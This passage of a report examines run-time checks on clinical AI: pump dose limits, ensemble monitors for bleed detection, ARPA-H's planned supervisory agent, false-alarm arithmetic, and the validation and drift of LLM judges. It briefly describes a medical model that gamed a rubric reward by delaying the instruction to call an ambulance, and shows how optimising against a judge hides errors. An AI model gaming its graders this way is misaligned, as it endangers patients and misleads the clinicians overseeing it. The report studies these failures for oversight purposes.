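The default is harder to set for an agent that adjusts heart drugs for patients at home. Leaving the prescription unchanged is the natural choice, but it is safe only for a limited time. Rahul Deo, co-founder of Atman Health, which is building such an agent, says a single wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm (Atman Health, 2026). The same can happen to a patient who stays on a dose that their kidneys no longer tolerate. The default therefore has to include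 a call to a clinician, a deadline for the response and a next step if nobody answers.

The hospital must also decide what happens when the check isn't working. An agent that changes prescriptions can reasonably stop until the check works again, provided the patient's clinicians know they have to take over. But a sepsis alert should probably go through unchecked.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

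Hospitals have long used one run-time check, the dose error reduction software in "smart" infusion pumps. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse programs. The software compares the programmed dose with a drug library, the hospital's own list of minimum and maximum doses for each drug and type of patient. If the dose is outside the range, the pump displays an alert before the infusion starts.

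The library contains soft limits, which the nurse can override after reading the alert, and hard limits, which require her to cancel or enter a different dose.

AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of these pumps in neonatal intensive care, where a misplaced decimal point can be very dangerous because the patients are so small. The study identified 160 attempts to exceed a dosing limit. These were a small share of all infusions, but they involved drugs such as fentanyl, insulin and morphine, at 5 to 24 times the maximum dose. It is unknown how many of these errors a nurse would have noticed without the pump, but the limits were worth having if even a few would have gone through.

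Soft limits had less effect. Staff in the same study overrode 79% of the alerts for doses above a soft maximum. That figure is hard to interpret because 17% of infusions generated most of the alerts. A baby who needs more of a drug than the library's soft maximum can set off an alert at every adjustment, and the nurse is right to override each one. But she also learns to ignore alerts on that baby's pump, and the next one might be caused by a typing error.

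A check also can't catch errors in infusions that bypass it. Staff can usually run a smart pump without the drug library by entering everything by hand. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, a safety warning from the body that accredits most US hospitals, cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the pump or its library made up about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) describes a children's hospital where staff at first used the software for only 46% of infusions. The hospital wanted to reach 75%, and updating the drug library did the most to raise use and reduce alerts.

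If errors are equally common with and without the library, a check that would catch 90% of them if staff always used it catches only 41% when they use it 46% of the time. Staff can also bypass a check on the dosing assistant. Suppose the check covers recommendations that go straight to the ordering screen, but a doctor can also ask the assistant a question in a chat window and type the answer into an order herself. That answer goes unchecked unless the hospital also checks the order.

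Pumps are also a guide to where to set each kind of limit. A hard limit at 150 mg of enoxaparin would block the correct dose for the 170 kg patient. A soft limit at 150 mg and a hard limit at 250 mg would let his doctor order that dose, but would still block an order for ten times the normal dose.

### Agreement between models

A brain scan can't be compared with a number on a label, as a dose can, so a check on image triage software needs another standard. A group at Stanford University used a panel of other models as the standard.

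In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested an "Ensembled Monitoring Model" on software that detects bleeding inside the skull. They trained five neural networks of different designs to do the same job as the software, using 18,370 head scans from a public competition, 41% of which showed a bleed. Each network classifies a new scan as showing a bleed or not, and the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the software. The monitor doesn't need a radiologist's label for the new scan or access to the software's internal workings, which vendors of commercial products rarely disclose.

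With radiologists' advice, the researchers turned the count into three levels of confidence.

| The software's answer | More confidence than usual | The usual confidence | Less confidence: the radiologist should set the answer aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The main tool they monitored was a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

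| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The software was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one network disagreed, and on 9% of those where all five agreed. But the 138 scans in the top right corner, where all five networks agreed with a wrong result, make up almost a quarter of the software's errors. On these, the monitor would have signalled to the radiologist to be more confident than usual. Fang and colleagues found that these scans mostly showed very faint bleeds or something that looked like a bleed, such as a calcium deposit. Their counts imply that 117 of the 138 were bleeds that the software and all five networks missed.

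The usefulness of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues resampled their scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed, and reported false-alarm rates and relative gains in accuracy. Their results for the "less confidence" warnings, converted into approximate counts per 1,000 scans, are as follows.

| Scans with a bleed | Software reports a bleed: wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Software reports no bleed: missed bleeds flagged | Right answers flagged |
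|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

When the software reports a bleed, warnings are most useful where bleeds are rare, because most of its false positives occur there. When it reports no bleed, warnings are most useful where bleeds are common. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), concludes that where bleeds are rare, false alarms on "no bleed" answers often outweigh the gains. That conclusion is debatable, because the comparison gives an unnecessary second look the same weight as a corrected error. A radiologist who has to read every scan anyway might gladly look more closely at 18 of them to find 4 missed bleeds.

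A bigger problem, shown in the last columns, is that the warnings catch only about a fifth of the bleeds the software misses. At 5% prevalence, it misses about 20 in every 1,000 scans. Flagging every scan on which any network disagreed would catch far more of these, but would also cause many more false alarms.

One threshold is also unlikely to suit a whole hospital. At the researchers' institution, about 35% of inpatient head scans showed a bleed, compared with 9% of outpatient scans and under 7% of emergency unit scans.

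These results come from old scans. No radiologist worked with the monitor, and the calculation assumes a radiologist who rechecks a scan is always right. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing how accurate the software was at each level of agreement, apparently on the same scans, which tends to make results look better than they will be on new scans. The monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, probably in part because the training scans included too few patients from some groups.

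Building such a monitor also takes a lot of labelled data. Performance improved with more training scans, up to roughly 10,000, and with four or five networks, and each new task needs its own training set. The vendor has not disclosed its product's training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out that the product and the monitor learned from the same scans and therefore make some of the same mistakes.

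### A supervisor for an autonomous agent

A radiologist still reads the scan, whatever the monitor reports. But the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding a check on software that would act without a person. Its ADVOCATE programme aims to produce an agent that looks after people with heart failure between clinic visits, and a separate agent that supervises the first. The agency has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year, of a total of $62.7 million.

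All of this is still a plan. Atman Health announced its award in September 2026, and ARPA-H's programme page, *ADVOCATE*, lists aims and awardees but no results. ARPA-H also acknowledges there that there is currently no clear way to ensure clinical agents operate safely at scale.

Three companies are building competing versions of the clinical agent, and two of them rely on rule screens. Updoc's language model talks to the patient and proposes an action, and a rules system built by clinicians checks the proposal against approved protocols before anything happens. For example, a protocol might allow a higher dose of a drug only if the patient has had a normal potassium test in the past week. The rules system would then block an increase proposed for a patient without such a test.

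Atman Health gives its language model even less authority. The model reads records and talks to patients by phone and chat, while a rules engine makes every clinical decision and records the reasons. The same chart should always lead to the same decision, and a cardiologist or regulator can see why. But the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, so nobody can test it as thoroughly as a rule with three conditions. With so many rules, one can also stop firing without anyone noticing, as the amiodarone reminder did.

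The third company, Tempus, is to receive up to $9.5 million. It plans to combine health records with data from devices such as home heart rate monitors, and to analyse a patient's case more deeply when something meaningful changes.

Stanford University holds the only award for the supervisory agent. ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), requires the supervisor to evaluate both what the patient tells the clinical agent and what the agent produces, then either let an action proceed or route it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor must bring it to a hard stop and switch it to a "safe mode". The document also calls for assessing the risks of both inaction and action, which is sensible because omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

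Stanford's design has three stages, each of which needs more computing power than the one before. An outlier filter looks for unusual outputs, a rule screen applies written limits, and an auditing agent built on a language model researches the case and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. This order is practical because the filter and rules can check everything the clinical agent produces in a fraction of a second, while the auditing agent may take minutes to look up guidelines and reread the chart. That delay is acceptable for a dose change but not for a patient who has just reported chest pain.

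The supervisor is meant to add a safeguard and also to replace an existing one, since ARPA-H wants to move past the current practice of having clinicians review and approve a model's output before it affects a patient. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells applicants that "more automation is preferred" for both agents and prescribes no particular method of proving safety. The agency argues that because nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, an agent that needs a doctor's approval for every step would not help the patients who most need it.

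In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that autonomous care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety." The programme's manager, Haider Warraich, told the same outlet that the supervisor would be harder to build than the clinical agent. If the supervisor is late or unreliable, there is no case for removing the doctor's approval, however good the clinical agent is.

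The call for proposals sets out 39 months of work, though the award announcement calls ADVOCATE a four-year programme.

| Month | Plan |
|---|---|
| 6 | First prototypes are ready for limited testing with patients and clinicians |
| 9 to 12 | An outside evaluator tests the agents on synthetic patients, and ARPA-H may drop some teams |
| 21 to 24 | The evaluator compares the clinical agents with cardiologists, using actual or simulated patients, and ARPA-H selects again |
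| 24 | Deadline for the clinical agents' submission to the FDA |
| 25 to 39 | Health systems randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care |

The outside evaluator is the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the studies with patients. Duke's consortium covers five health systems with large rural populations, according to the Duke Clinical Research Institute. Kaiser plans to start in shadow mode, in which the software processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. To keep the roles separate, ARPA-H barred health systems that applied to run these studies from also applying to build either agent.

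The supervisor is supposed to follow its own regulatory path and qualify as a Medical Device Development Tool, a status the FDA gives to methods it accepts for evaluating other devices. ARPA-H hopes this will make it the standard way to monitor agents for any disease. But only one team is working on it, so the selection rounds can't replace a weak supervisor with a better one.

ARPA-H wants the clinical agents' serious error rate below 5% in the first year and below 3% in the second. Even at 3%, the supervisor would have many serious errors to catch.

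### The arithmetic of false alarms

How much a check can catch has to be weighed against how often it interrupts people for nothing. Suppose that the tools in a group of hospitals produce 10,000 recommendations a day and that 0.5% of them, or 50, are unsafe. The check has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 45 and misses 5. Its specificity, the share of safe recommendations that it correctly passes, is 95%. That sounds high, but 5% of the 9,950 safe recommendations is about 498 false alarms. Staff get 543 alarms a day, and only 45 are right:

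PPV = 45 ÷ (45 + 498) ≈ 8%

More generally, with p as the unsafe share of recommendations:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Specificity matters so much here because p is tiny. That makes 1 − p in the formula almost 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. If a pharmacist needs five minutes for each alarm, 543 alarms take about 45 hours, a full working day for nearly six people.

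| Specificity | False alarms a day | All alarms a day | PPV | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 543 | 8% | 45 hours |
| 99% | 100 | 145 | 31% | 12 hours |
| 99.5% | 50 | 95 | 47% | 8 hours |
| 99.9% | 10 | 55 | 82% | 5 hours |

At 99.5% specificity, one pharmacist could review every alarm in a shift, and about half the alarms would be correct. This is a reasonable target for the example, though a hospital with more staff or more dangerous drugs might accept a lower figure. Reaching it means cutting false alarms to a tenth of what they are at 95% specificity, without losing sensitivity. Loosening the limits wouldn't achieve this, because it would also let more unsafe recommendations through.

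Checking in stages is one way to get closer. Suppose a slower, more thorough check reviews only the 543 recommendations that the first one flagged, and that it also has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Staff would then get about 65 alarms a day, 40 of them correct, and PPV would rise from 8% to 62%. Missed errors would also rise, from 5 to almost 10, because each stage misses some. This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both misread the same charts, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. It is unclear from ARPA-H's brief description of Stanford's supervisor whether its later stages check every recommendation or only those flagged earlier, and the balance between misses and false alarms depends on which they do.

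As the assistant improves, a larger share of the check's alarms are false. If the developer improves the assistant so that only 10 of the 10,000 recommendations are unsafe, the check at 95% specificity catches 9 and still raises about 500 false alarms, so PPV falls below 2%. Patients are safer than before, but the check looks broken to the pharmacist. If ARPA-H's 3% target means 3% of actions, an agent that only just met it would make 300 serious errors in 10,000 recommendations. The same check would catch 270 of these with a PPV of 36%, which is more tolerable for staff, but 30 serious errors a day would get through.

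### What clinicians do with the alarms

Clinicians who see many alarms, most of them false, begin to dismiss them without much thought. This alert fatigue can also lead staff to work around the check, as Hughes and colleagues note about infusion pumps.

If staff overrode 79% of the 543 alarms at random, the same rate as the neonatal nurses, they would act on only about 9 of the 45 true ones. The other 36 unsafe recommendations would reach patients, along with the 5 that the check missed, so the check's effective sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 19%.

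Real overrides aren't random, though. Staff who could perfectly tell true alarms from false ones would override all 498 false alarms, 92% of the total, and no patient would be worse off. An override rate of 79% is therefore compatible with a check that works well and with one that hardly works. The response to the apixaban and rivaroxaban alerts described earlier is also hard to interpret. Clinicians changed the prescription in 34% of encounters, but the other 66% may include careless dismissals, justified decisions to keep the dose, or both.

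To find out, a hospital has to review a sample of overridden alarms and judge whether each override was right. This is feasible because overrides are logged and there are few enough to review. Errors that the check passed are much harder to find. In the example, 5 of the roughly 9,460 recommendations that passed are unsafe, so a reviewer who picked cases at random would have to read around 1,900 to find one.

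## Using one language model to check another

A run-time check can compare a dose with a limit, but most of what a language model writes isn't a dose. Suppose a doctor asks the dosing assistant whether an 82-year-old with a clot can restart enoxaparin four days after hip surgery. The assistant replies with three paragraphs about timing, signs of bleeding and when to call the surgeon. Two good doctors would write different replies, and both could be right.

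Older tools could usually be checked against a known answer. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give the example of a surgical risk calculator built on the records of 1.4 million patients. The records include whether each patient died or had a complication, so anyone can check the predictions. Free text has no recorded answer to check it against, and software that measures how closely it resembles a doctor's note doesn't work well. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* reports that this method failed because the doctors' notes were terse and full of local abbreviations, so a correct answer in full sentences had few words in common with them. The researchers instead had three clinicians score the answers by hand, for six models and ten cases.

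People can read 60 answers themselves, but the group of hospitals in the earlier example produces 10,000 recommendations a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 833 hours, a full working day for more than 100 people. Developers and hospitals therefore use an AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's output against stated criteria. Stanford's planned auditing agent would be one.

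### From rubric to verdict

A judge starts from a rubric, a list of criteria that clinicians write or approve. For the question about restarting enoxaparin, the criteria might be that the answer accounts for the surgery, fits the patient's kidney function, and lists the signs of bleeding the doctor should look for.

The judge also needs the doctor's question, the relevant parts of the chart and preferably the drug label. If it receives only the assistant's answer, it can assess whether the answer sounds reasonable, but not whether it fits the patient. It then marks each criterion as pass or fail, or gives it a score, usually with a reason.

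As with any run-time check, the hospital decides in advance what happens after each verdict. For example, it might hold any answer that fails the kidney criterion but release one that fails only on tone. If the judge gives scores, someone also has to choose a threshold.

Finally, the team calibrates the judge, which has little to do with calibrating a risk score. Clinicians grade a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team adjusts the instructions, example answers or threshold until the judge's grades are close enough to the clinicians'. The team should then test the judge on answers it did not use for the adjustments. Calibration can make a judge apply its criteria more consistently, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric. If the rubric doesn't mention bleeding, a well-calibrated judge can give full marks to an answer with no warning about bleeding.

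### How 90% agreement can mean nothing

Developers often report a judge's rate of agreement with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example that shows how uninformative this rate can be. In it, a judge checks whether each of 100 AI-written notes preserved an instruction to seek emergency care. In both columns below, the judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones.

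| | Unsafe notes are common | Unsafe notes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes, according to clinicians | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes the judge catches | 45 | 0 |
| Safe notes the judge wrongly flags | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand column the judge is useless. A program that passed all 100 notes without reading them would agree with the clinicians on 95. The arithmetic is simple, with p as the share of unsafe notes:

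Agreement = sensitivity × p + specificity × (1 − p)

When p is 5%, sensitivity contributes almost nothing to the total. If 0.5% of recommendations are unsafe, as in the earlier example, a judge that misses all of them can still reach 99.5% agreement.

Cohen's kappa exposes the problem here because it corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. But it doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms, so a hospital also needs the four counts behind the percentages, especially how many unsafe answers the clinicians found and how many of those the judge caught.

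### Judges of clinical advice

In *Large language models as judges for clinical generative AI evaluation*, Gershon and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of answers from a pediatric decision-support system. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the models agreed with physicians when they rated safety on an ordered scale. When the prompt asked for pass or fail instead, the models passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Their sensitivity to unsafe answers was therefore 11% at best, so they would catch about five or six of every 50 at most.

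One possible explanation is that the judges ranked unsafe answers below safe ones but set the passing score far too low. If so, a hospital could ask the judge for a score and set its own threshold, though it would have to test that threshold on its own cases. Adding more judges looks less promising. In the same study, panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most judges make.

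Other results are much better. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge on an assistant that answers patients' questions around the time of surgery. Physicians classified 1,285 interactions with 112 patients at two Mayo Clinic sites, and the judge agreed with them on 93.1%, with a kappa of 0.85. It correctly classified 94.6% of the correct answers and about 90% of the wrong ones. The published rates imply that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, so the judge couldn't have reached this level of agreement by passing every answer. But not every wrong answer is dangerous, and a judge that catches most wrong answers could still miss the few dangerous ones.

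*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* compared a language model judge with a panel of four radiologists on 1,200 AI-written responses for patients. The judge and the panel agreed on 90.5% of the responses. The judge was stricter than the panel on 102, and it gave the top score to two that the panel considered inaccurate. The study divides those two by all 1,200 responses to get a critical miss rate of 0.17%. Measuring how well the judge catches errors requires dividing by the number of inaccurate responses instead.

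Completeness seems to be harder to judge. DeLucia and colleagues (2026) studied a medical chatbot's answers to patients. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues' summary of the study, language models used as judges performed close to chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that something was missing, they rarely identified the same omission.

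These studies differ in their models, prompts and definitions of an error, so their results can't be combined into a general sensitivity for AI judges. They do suggest that a judge's performance on one task is a poor predictor of its performance on another. A hospital that wants to use the Mayo Clinic judge to check its dosing assistant would have to validate the judge again for that task.

### Reading the radiologist's report

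A language model can also help to check a tool without grading anything the tool wrote. For example, every head scan that goes through image triage software eventually gets a radiologist's report. A model can read the report, extract whether the radiologist saw a bleed, and compare this with the software's answer. This is easier than judging advice, because the model only has to find an opinion that a doctor has already given.

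Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tried this on a commercial bleed detector made by Viz.ai, using 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Nine language models read the summary paragraph of each scan's report. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the paragraphs, set aside 236 as ambiguous or incomplete, and used the other 1,490 to grade the models.

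The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, found 85% of the reports that described a bleed. Of the reports it labelled as describing a bleed, 78% did describe one. The smallest model did no better than chance. These results look worse than they would in routine use because the sample consisted mainly of cases where the models' consensus and the detector disagreed. Some mistakes also occurred because the prompt included little about anatomy, and models often counted a swelling on the scalp as a bleed inside the skull.

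The choice of reader also changed the detector's score. Flanders and colleagues measured the detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The same detector, on the same scans, scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to the nine-model vote between March and April would see a higher score in April even if the detector had not improved.

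In a larger study that Flanders and colleagues describe, Rohren and colleagues used GPT-4o to read reports on 332,809 head scans from 37 radiology practices. In a manual review of 200 scans, the model missed only one bleed that a report described. The detector had flagged all 200 scans, so the review is weak evidence about how well the model reads reports on bleeds the detector missed.

In the 14-hospital study, the radiologists could see the detector's result when they wrote their reports. If a false "no bleed" led a radiologist to overlook a faint bleed, the report would match the detector's result and the method would count the error as a success. Still, this is probably the most practical use of language models for checking so far, because it uses an opinion doctors already write down. Checking a dosing assistant this way would require a pharmacist to work out each dose independently.

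### What judges miss in clinical notes

The most detailed experiments on judges concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Scribes don't recommend treatment, so their error rates don't carry over to decision support, but the experiments do show how judges fail.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy with one planted error, either a fact removed or something added or altered. They tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The judges scored the flawed copy below the clean note 79% to 94% of the time when content was added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was removed. Both ranges count ties as half, and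 chance is 50%.

In practice, a judge has only one note and no error-free version to compare it with. The table shows how often different methods flagged notes with an omission and notes without one.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, average of eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pass or fail for accuracy and completeness, average of eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
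| List the facts in the transcript, then check each one in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt, with more computing time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two methods flag clean notes almost as often as flawed ones. Rewording the prompts and having software search for better ones didn't help much. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the judge looking for text to object to, which an omission doesn't provide. Listing the facts first replaces "Is anything missing?" with specific questions, such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?"

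The better method still misses almost two thirds of the notes with an omission, and about 40% of those where the missing fact was critical. Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the fact is gone from its proper place but still appears elsewhere in the note. The thresholds also worked poorly on real notes from commercial scribes, where the single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those in which earlier checks had confirmed no error. After the researchers reset its threshold, it flagged 32% and 5% respectively. Fox works for Composo, which runs its own judge, though the results don't make such products look good.

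The repair is also harder to apply to decision support. A model checking a scribe's note can use the transcript, which contains every fact that could belong in the note. A model checking recommendations has no such reference unless specialists list what could belong in them, as they did for NOHARM. Without that list, it might miss the same things as the assistant.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same team, shows how much the results depend on the instructions. The researchers had one model review 1,295 suspected errors in 115 notes from three commercial scribes twice, with the same evidence and settings. When told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, the model confirmed 9.3% of them. When told instead to confirm a suspected error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note was filed, it confirmed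 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%.

An error rate from a judge can't be interpreted without the instruction that produced it. The two instructions set different standards, so the difference in results doesn't show that judges are highly sensitive to small changes in wording. But a vendor could make its product look safe or dangerous just by choosing the instruction. The choice of model matters too. Under the strict instruction, a model from another company found errors in 55% of the same notes. Neither standard is obviously right, but the strict figures probably undercount errors, because two clinicians reviewed 13 important suspected errors that the strict panel had rejected and considered all 13 genuine.

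### When the judge also picks the winner

Suppose the developer tests two versions of the dosing assistant's prompt on 1,000 questions. The language model judging the answers reliably catches wrong doses but has no criterion for missing warnings about bleeding.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a wrong dose | 10 | 4 |
| Answers without a necessary warning | 10 | 25 |
| Errors the judge counts | 10 | 4 |
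| All errors | 20 | 29 |

The developer picks version B, and the judge's report shows errors falling by 60% when they actually rise by 45%. This can happen without any dishonesty. If the developer repeats the process with hundreds of prompts, or trains the model on the judge's scores, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones the judge doesn't detect. The judge's score is then no longer a test of the assistant, because the developer built the assistant to do well on it.

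Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a medical model earned points for each item on a rubric. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the points with extra advice. On criteria that physicians had kept separate, its answers became less appropriate than before training. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when one model judged the answers, but by only 13.1 when a model from a different family did. The same prompt reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model tested. None of this work measured harm to patients, and much of it has not yet been peer reviewed.

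Language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer answers and answers from their own model family. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using a judge from a different family than the model it grades. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* went further and barred judges from grading any model by their own developer. For 24% of the responses, the judges could not reach a majority on a critical item, and another language model decided. Keeping judges from grading related models reduces favouritism, but it doesn't help with a mistake that all the models make.

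A stronger safeguard is to keep the judge out of the final test. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose having clinicians grade answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which version wrote which, on a sealed set of cases that played no part in development. The set has to stay sealed because once a developer uses the results to guide the next revision, the cases become part of development. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), whose authors include FDA scientists, warns of the same problem with fixed benchmarks.

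### Did the tool change, or the judge?

Another company usually hosts the judge model and can update it without notice. If the dosing assistant's average score drops, the assistant may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. A hospital that guesses wrong either withdraws a sound tool or keeps using a faulty one.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes changes in the judge model from changes in the system it checks by using a fixed set of cases that people have already graded. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of these cases again. The cases and their human grades never change, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed.

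The difficulty is deciding when a shift is more than noise. Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the gap is rescaled so that 0.5 means the judge and the human agree:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

The stake starts at 1. To test whether the judge has become more generous, the method multiplies the stake after each case by

1 + λ × (g − g₀)

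where g₀ is the average gap at the start and λ is the size of the bet, chosen only from earlier results. A second stake bets that the judge has become stricter. If the judge hasn't changed, each bet breaks even on average, and a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. With two stakes, the risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks. Suppose g₀ is 0.5, λ is 1 and an update makes the judge score every case 0.2 higher. Then g is 0.6, the stake grows by 10% per case, and the alarm sounds after 39 cases. Real scores are noisier, so it would usually take longer.

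The more common practice is to run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. Every test is another chance of a false alarm, and in Li's experiments this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

When the tool's scores drop, Li's method waits for a set number of further items. If the fixed cases have raised an alarm by then, it attributes the drop to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the drop to the tool. Li tested the method on two real changes to the judge. When one Gemini model silently replaced another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When the judge got a stricter prompt, which also lowered the tool's scores, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. Neither dataset was clinical, so a hospital would have to check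 how quickly the method works with its own cases and judge.

If both alarms sound within the waiting period, the method always attributes the problem to the judge. A decline in a dosing assistant in the same week as a judge update could therefore go unnoticed until someone investigated further. The fixed cases also become less representative as patients and treatments change, so a judge can score last year's cases exactly as before and still do badly on questions about a new drug.

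### What clinicians still have to do

Abou Mrad and colleagues combine several of these precautions. Before testing the judge, the team records and freezes its model version, instructions, rubric, example answers and settings. Any change to these requires a new test. The team uses fixed reference cases to detect changes it didn't make. Clinicians also review a random sample of current answers, including ones the judge passed, without seeing its verdicts.

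The random sample matters because a judge can't refer a case to a human if it doesn't detect the problem. The reason for hiding the verdicts comes from a mammography study, in which incorrect suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

These checks take time from clinicians, who have little to spare. If they review 300 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed and find none unsafe, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed answers are unsafe. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 answers and 250 hours, and clinicians have to repeat the work after every important change to the judge or the tool. In the earlier example, the 5 unsafe recommendations that the check missed each day were only about 0.05% of the answers it passed, so even 250 hours of review might not be enough to find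 the problem.

Simple items may take less than five minutes each to check. A physician in Fox and colleagues' omission study checked 70 items in 58 minutes, about 50 seconds each, though many of these concerned a single fact. A recommendation for a patient with a long chart could easily take more than five minutes.

Measuring the judge's sensitivity takes even more clinician time because it requires unsafe answers, which are rare. If 0.5% of answers are unsafe, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen answers to find 50, which would take 833 hours. Planting errors in otherwise good answers takes far less time. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and the scribe experiments showed how much results can shift on real notes. A sensible compromise is to estimate sensitivity with planted errors and check a smaller random sample for kinds of error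 that nobody thought to plant.

One reviewer per answer may not be enough either. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. In a study of 124 urology consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three specialists agreed only slightly to fairly on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgment was used. Having three clinicians grade each of the 300 answers takes 75 hours instead of 25, not counting time to discuss disagreements.

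Whether hospitals could afford this is unknown, and Abou Mrad and colleagues present their requirements as proposals that still need testing. One of them co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for autonomous clinical AI. The FDA has so far only asked how a supervisory agent should be evaluated. Current practice falls well short of the proposals. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human expert check the judge, and the others used a median of three experts.

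## Detecting deterioration over time

A clinician who grades 300 of a tool's answers in March learns how good the tool was that month, but finding out whether it has since got worse takes repeated measurement. "Continuous" measurement means little until the hospital has decided how many outputs to sample each week, how large a decline matters, and how long it can take to detect one.

For the dosing assistant, a hospital might review 20 randomly chosen recommendations a week, accept an unsafe rate of 2%, and want an alarm within six months if the rate doubles to 4%. If the assistant produces 2,000 recommendations a week, doubling the rate adds 40 unsafe ones a week, or about 1,000 in six months. A hospital that can't tolerate this has to review more cases or accept more false alarms. Updating a dashboard every minute doesn't speed up detection if clinicians grade only 20 recommendations a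 week.

### Inputs, outputs and results

A hospital can monitor the data that goes into a tool, the recommendations that come out, or whether those recommendations were right.

| Monitoring of | Dosing assistant | Sepsis alert | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Average recorded weight; share of charts without a kidney test | Blood counts per patient; share of patients with cancer | Changes in how the tool uses the chart |
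| Outputs | Average dose; share of reduced doses | Alerts per day; average score | Errors that leave the overall mix unchanged |
| Results | Share of reviewed recommendations that were unsafe | Share of sepsis cases caught | Rare errors, and errors too recent to have a known result |

A model's inputs and outputs are available immediately and in large numbers, and they can be monitored without anyone having to judge them. Assessing results requires ground truth, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes checking a model's outputs against it as attractive but often infeasible.

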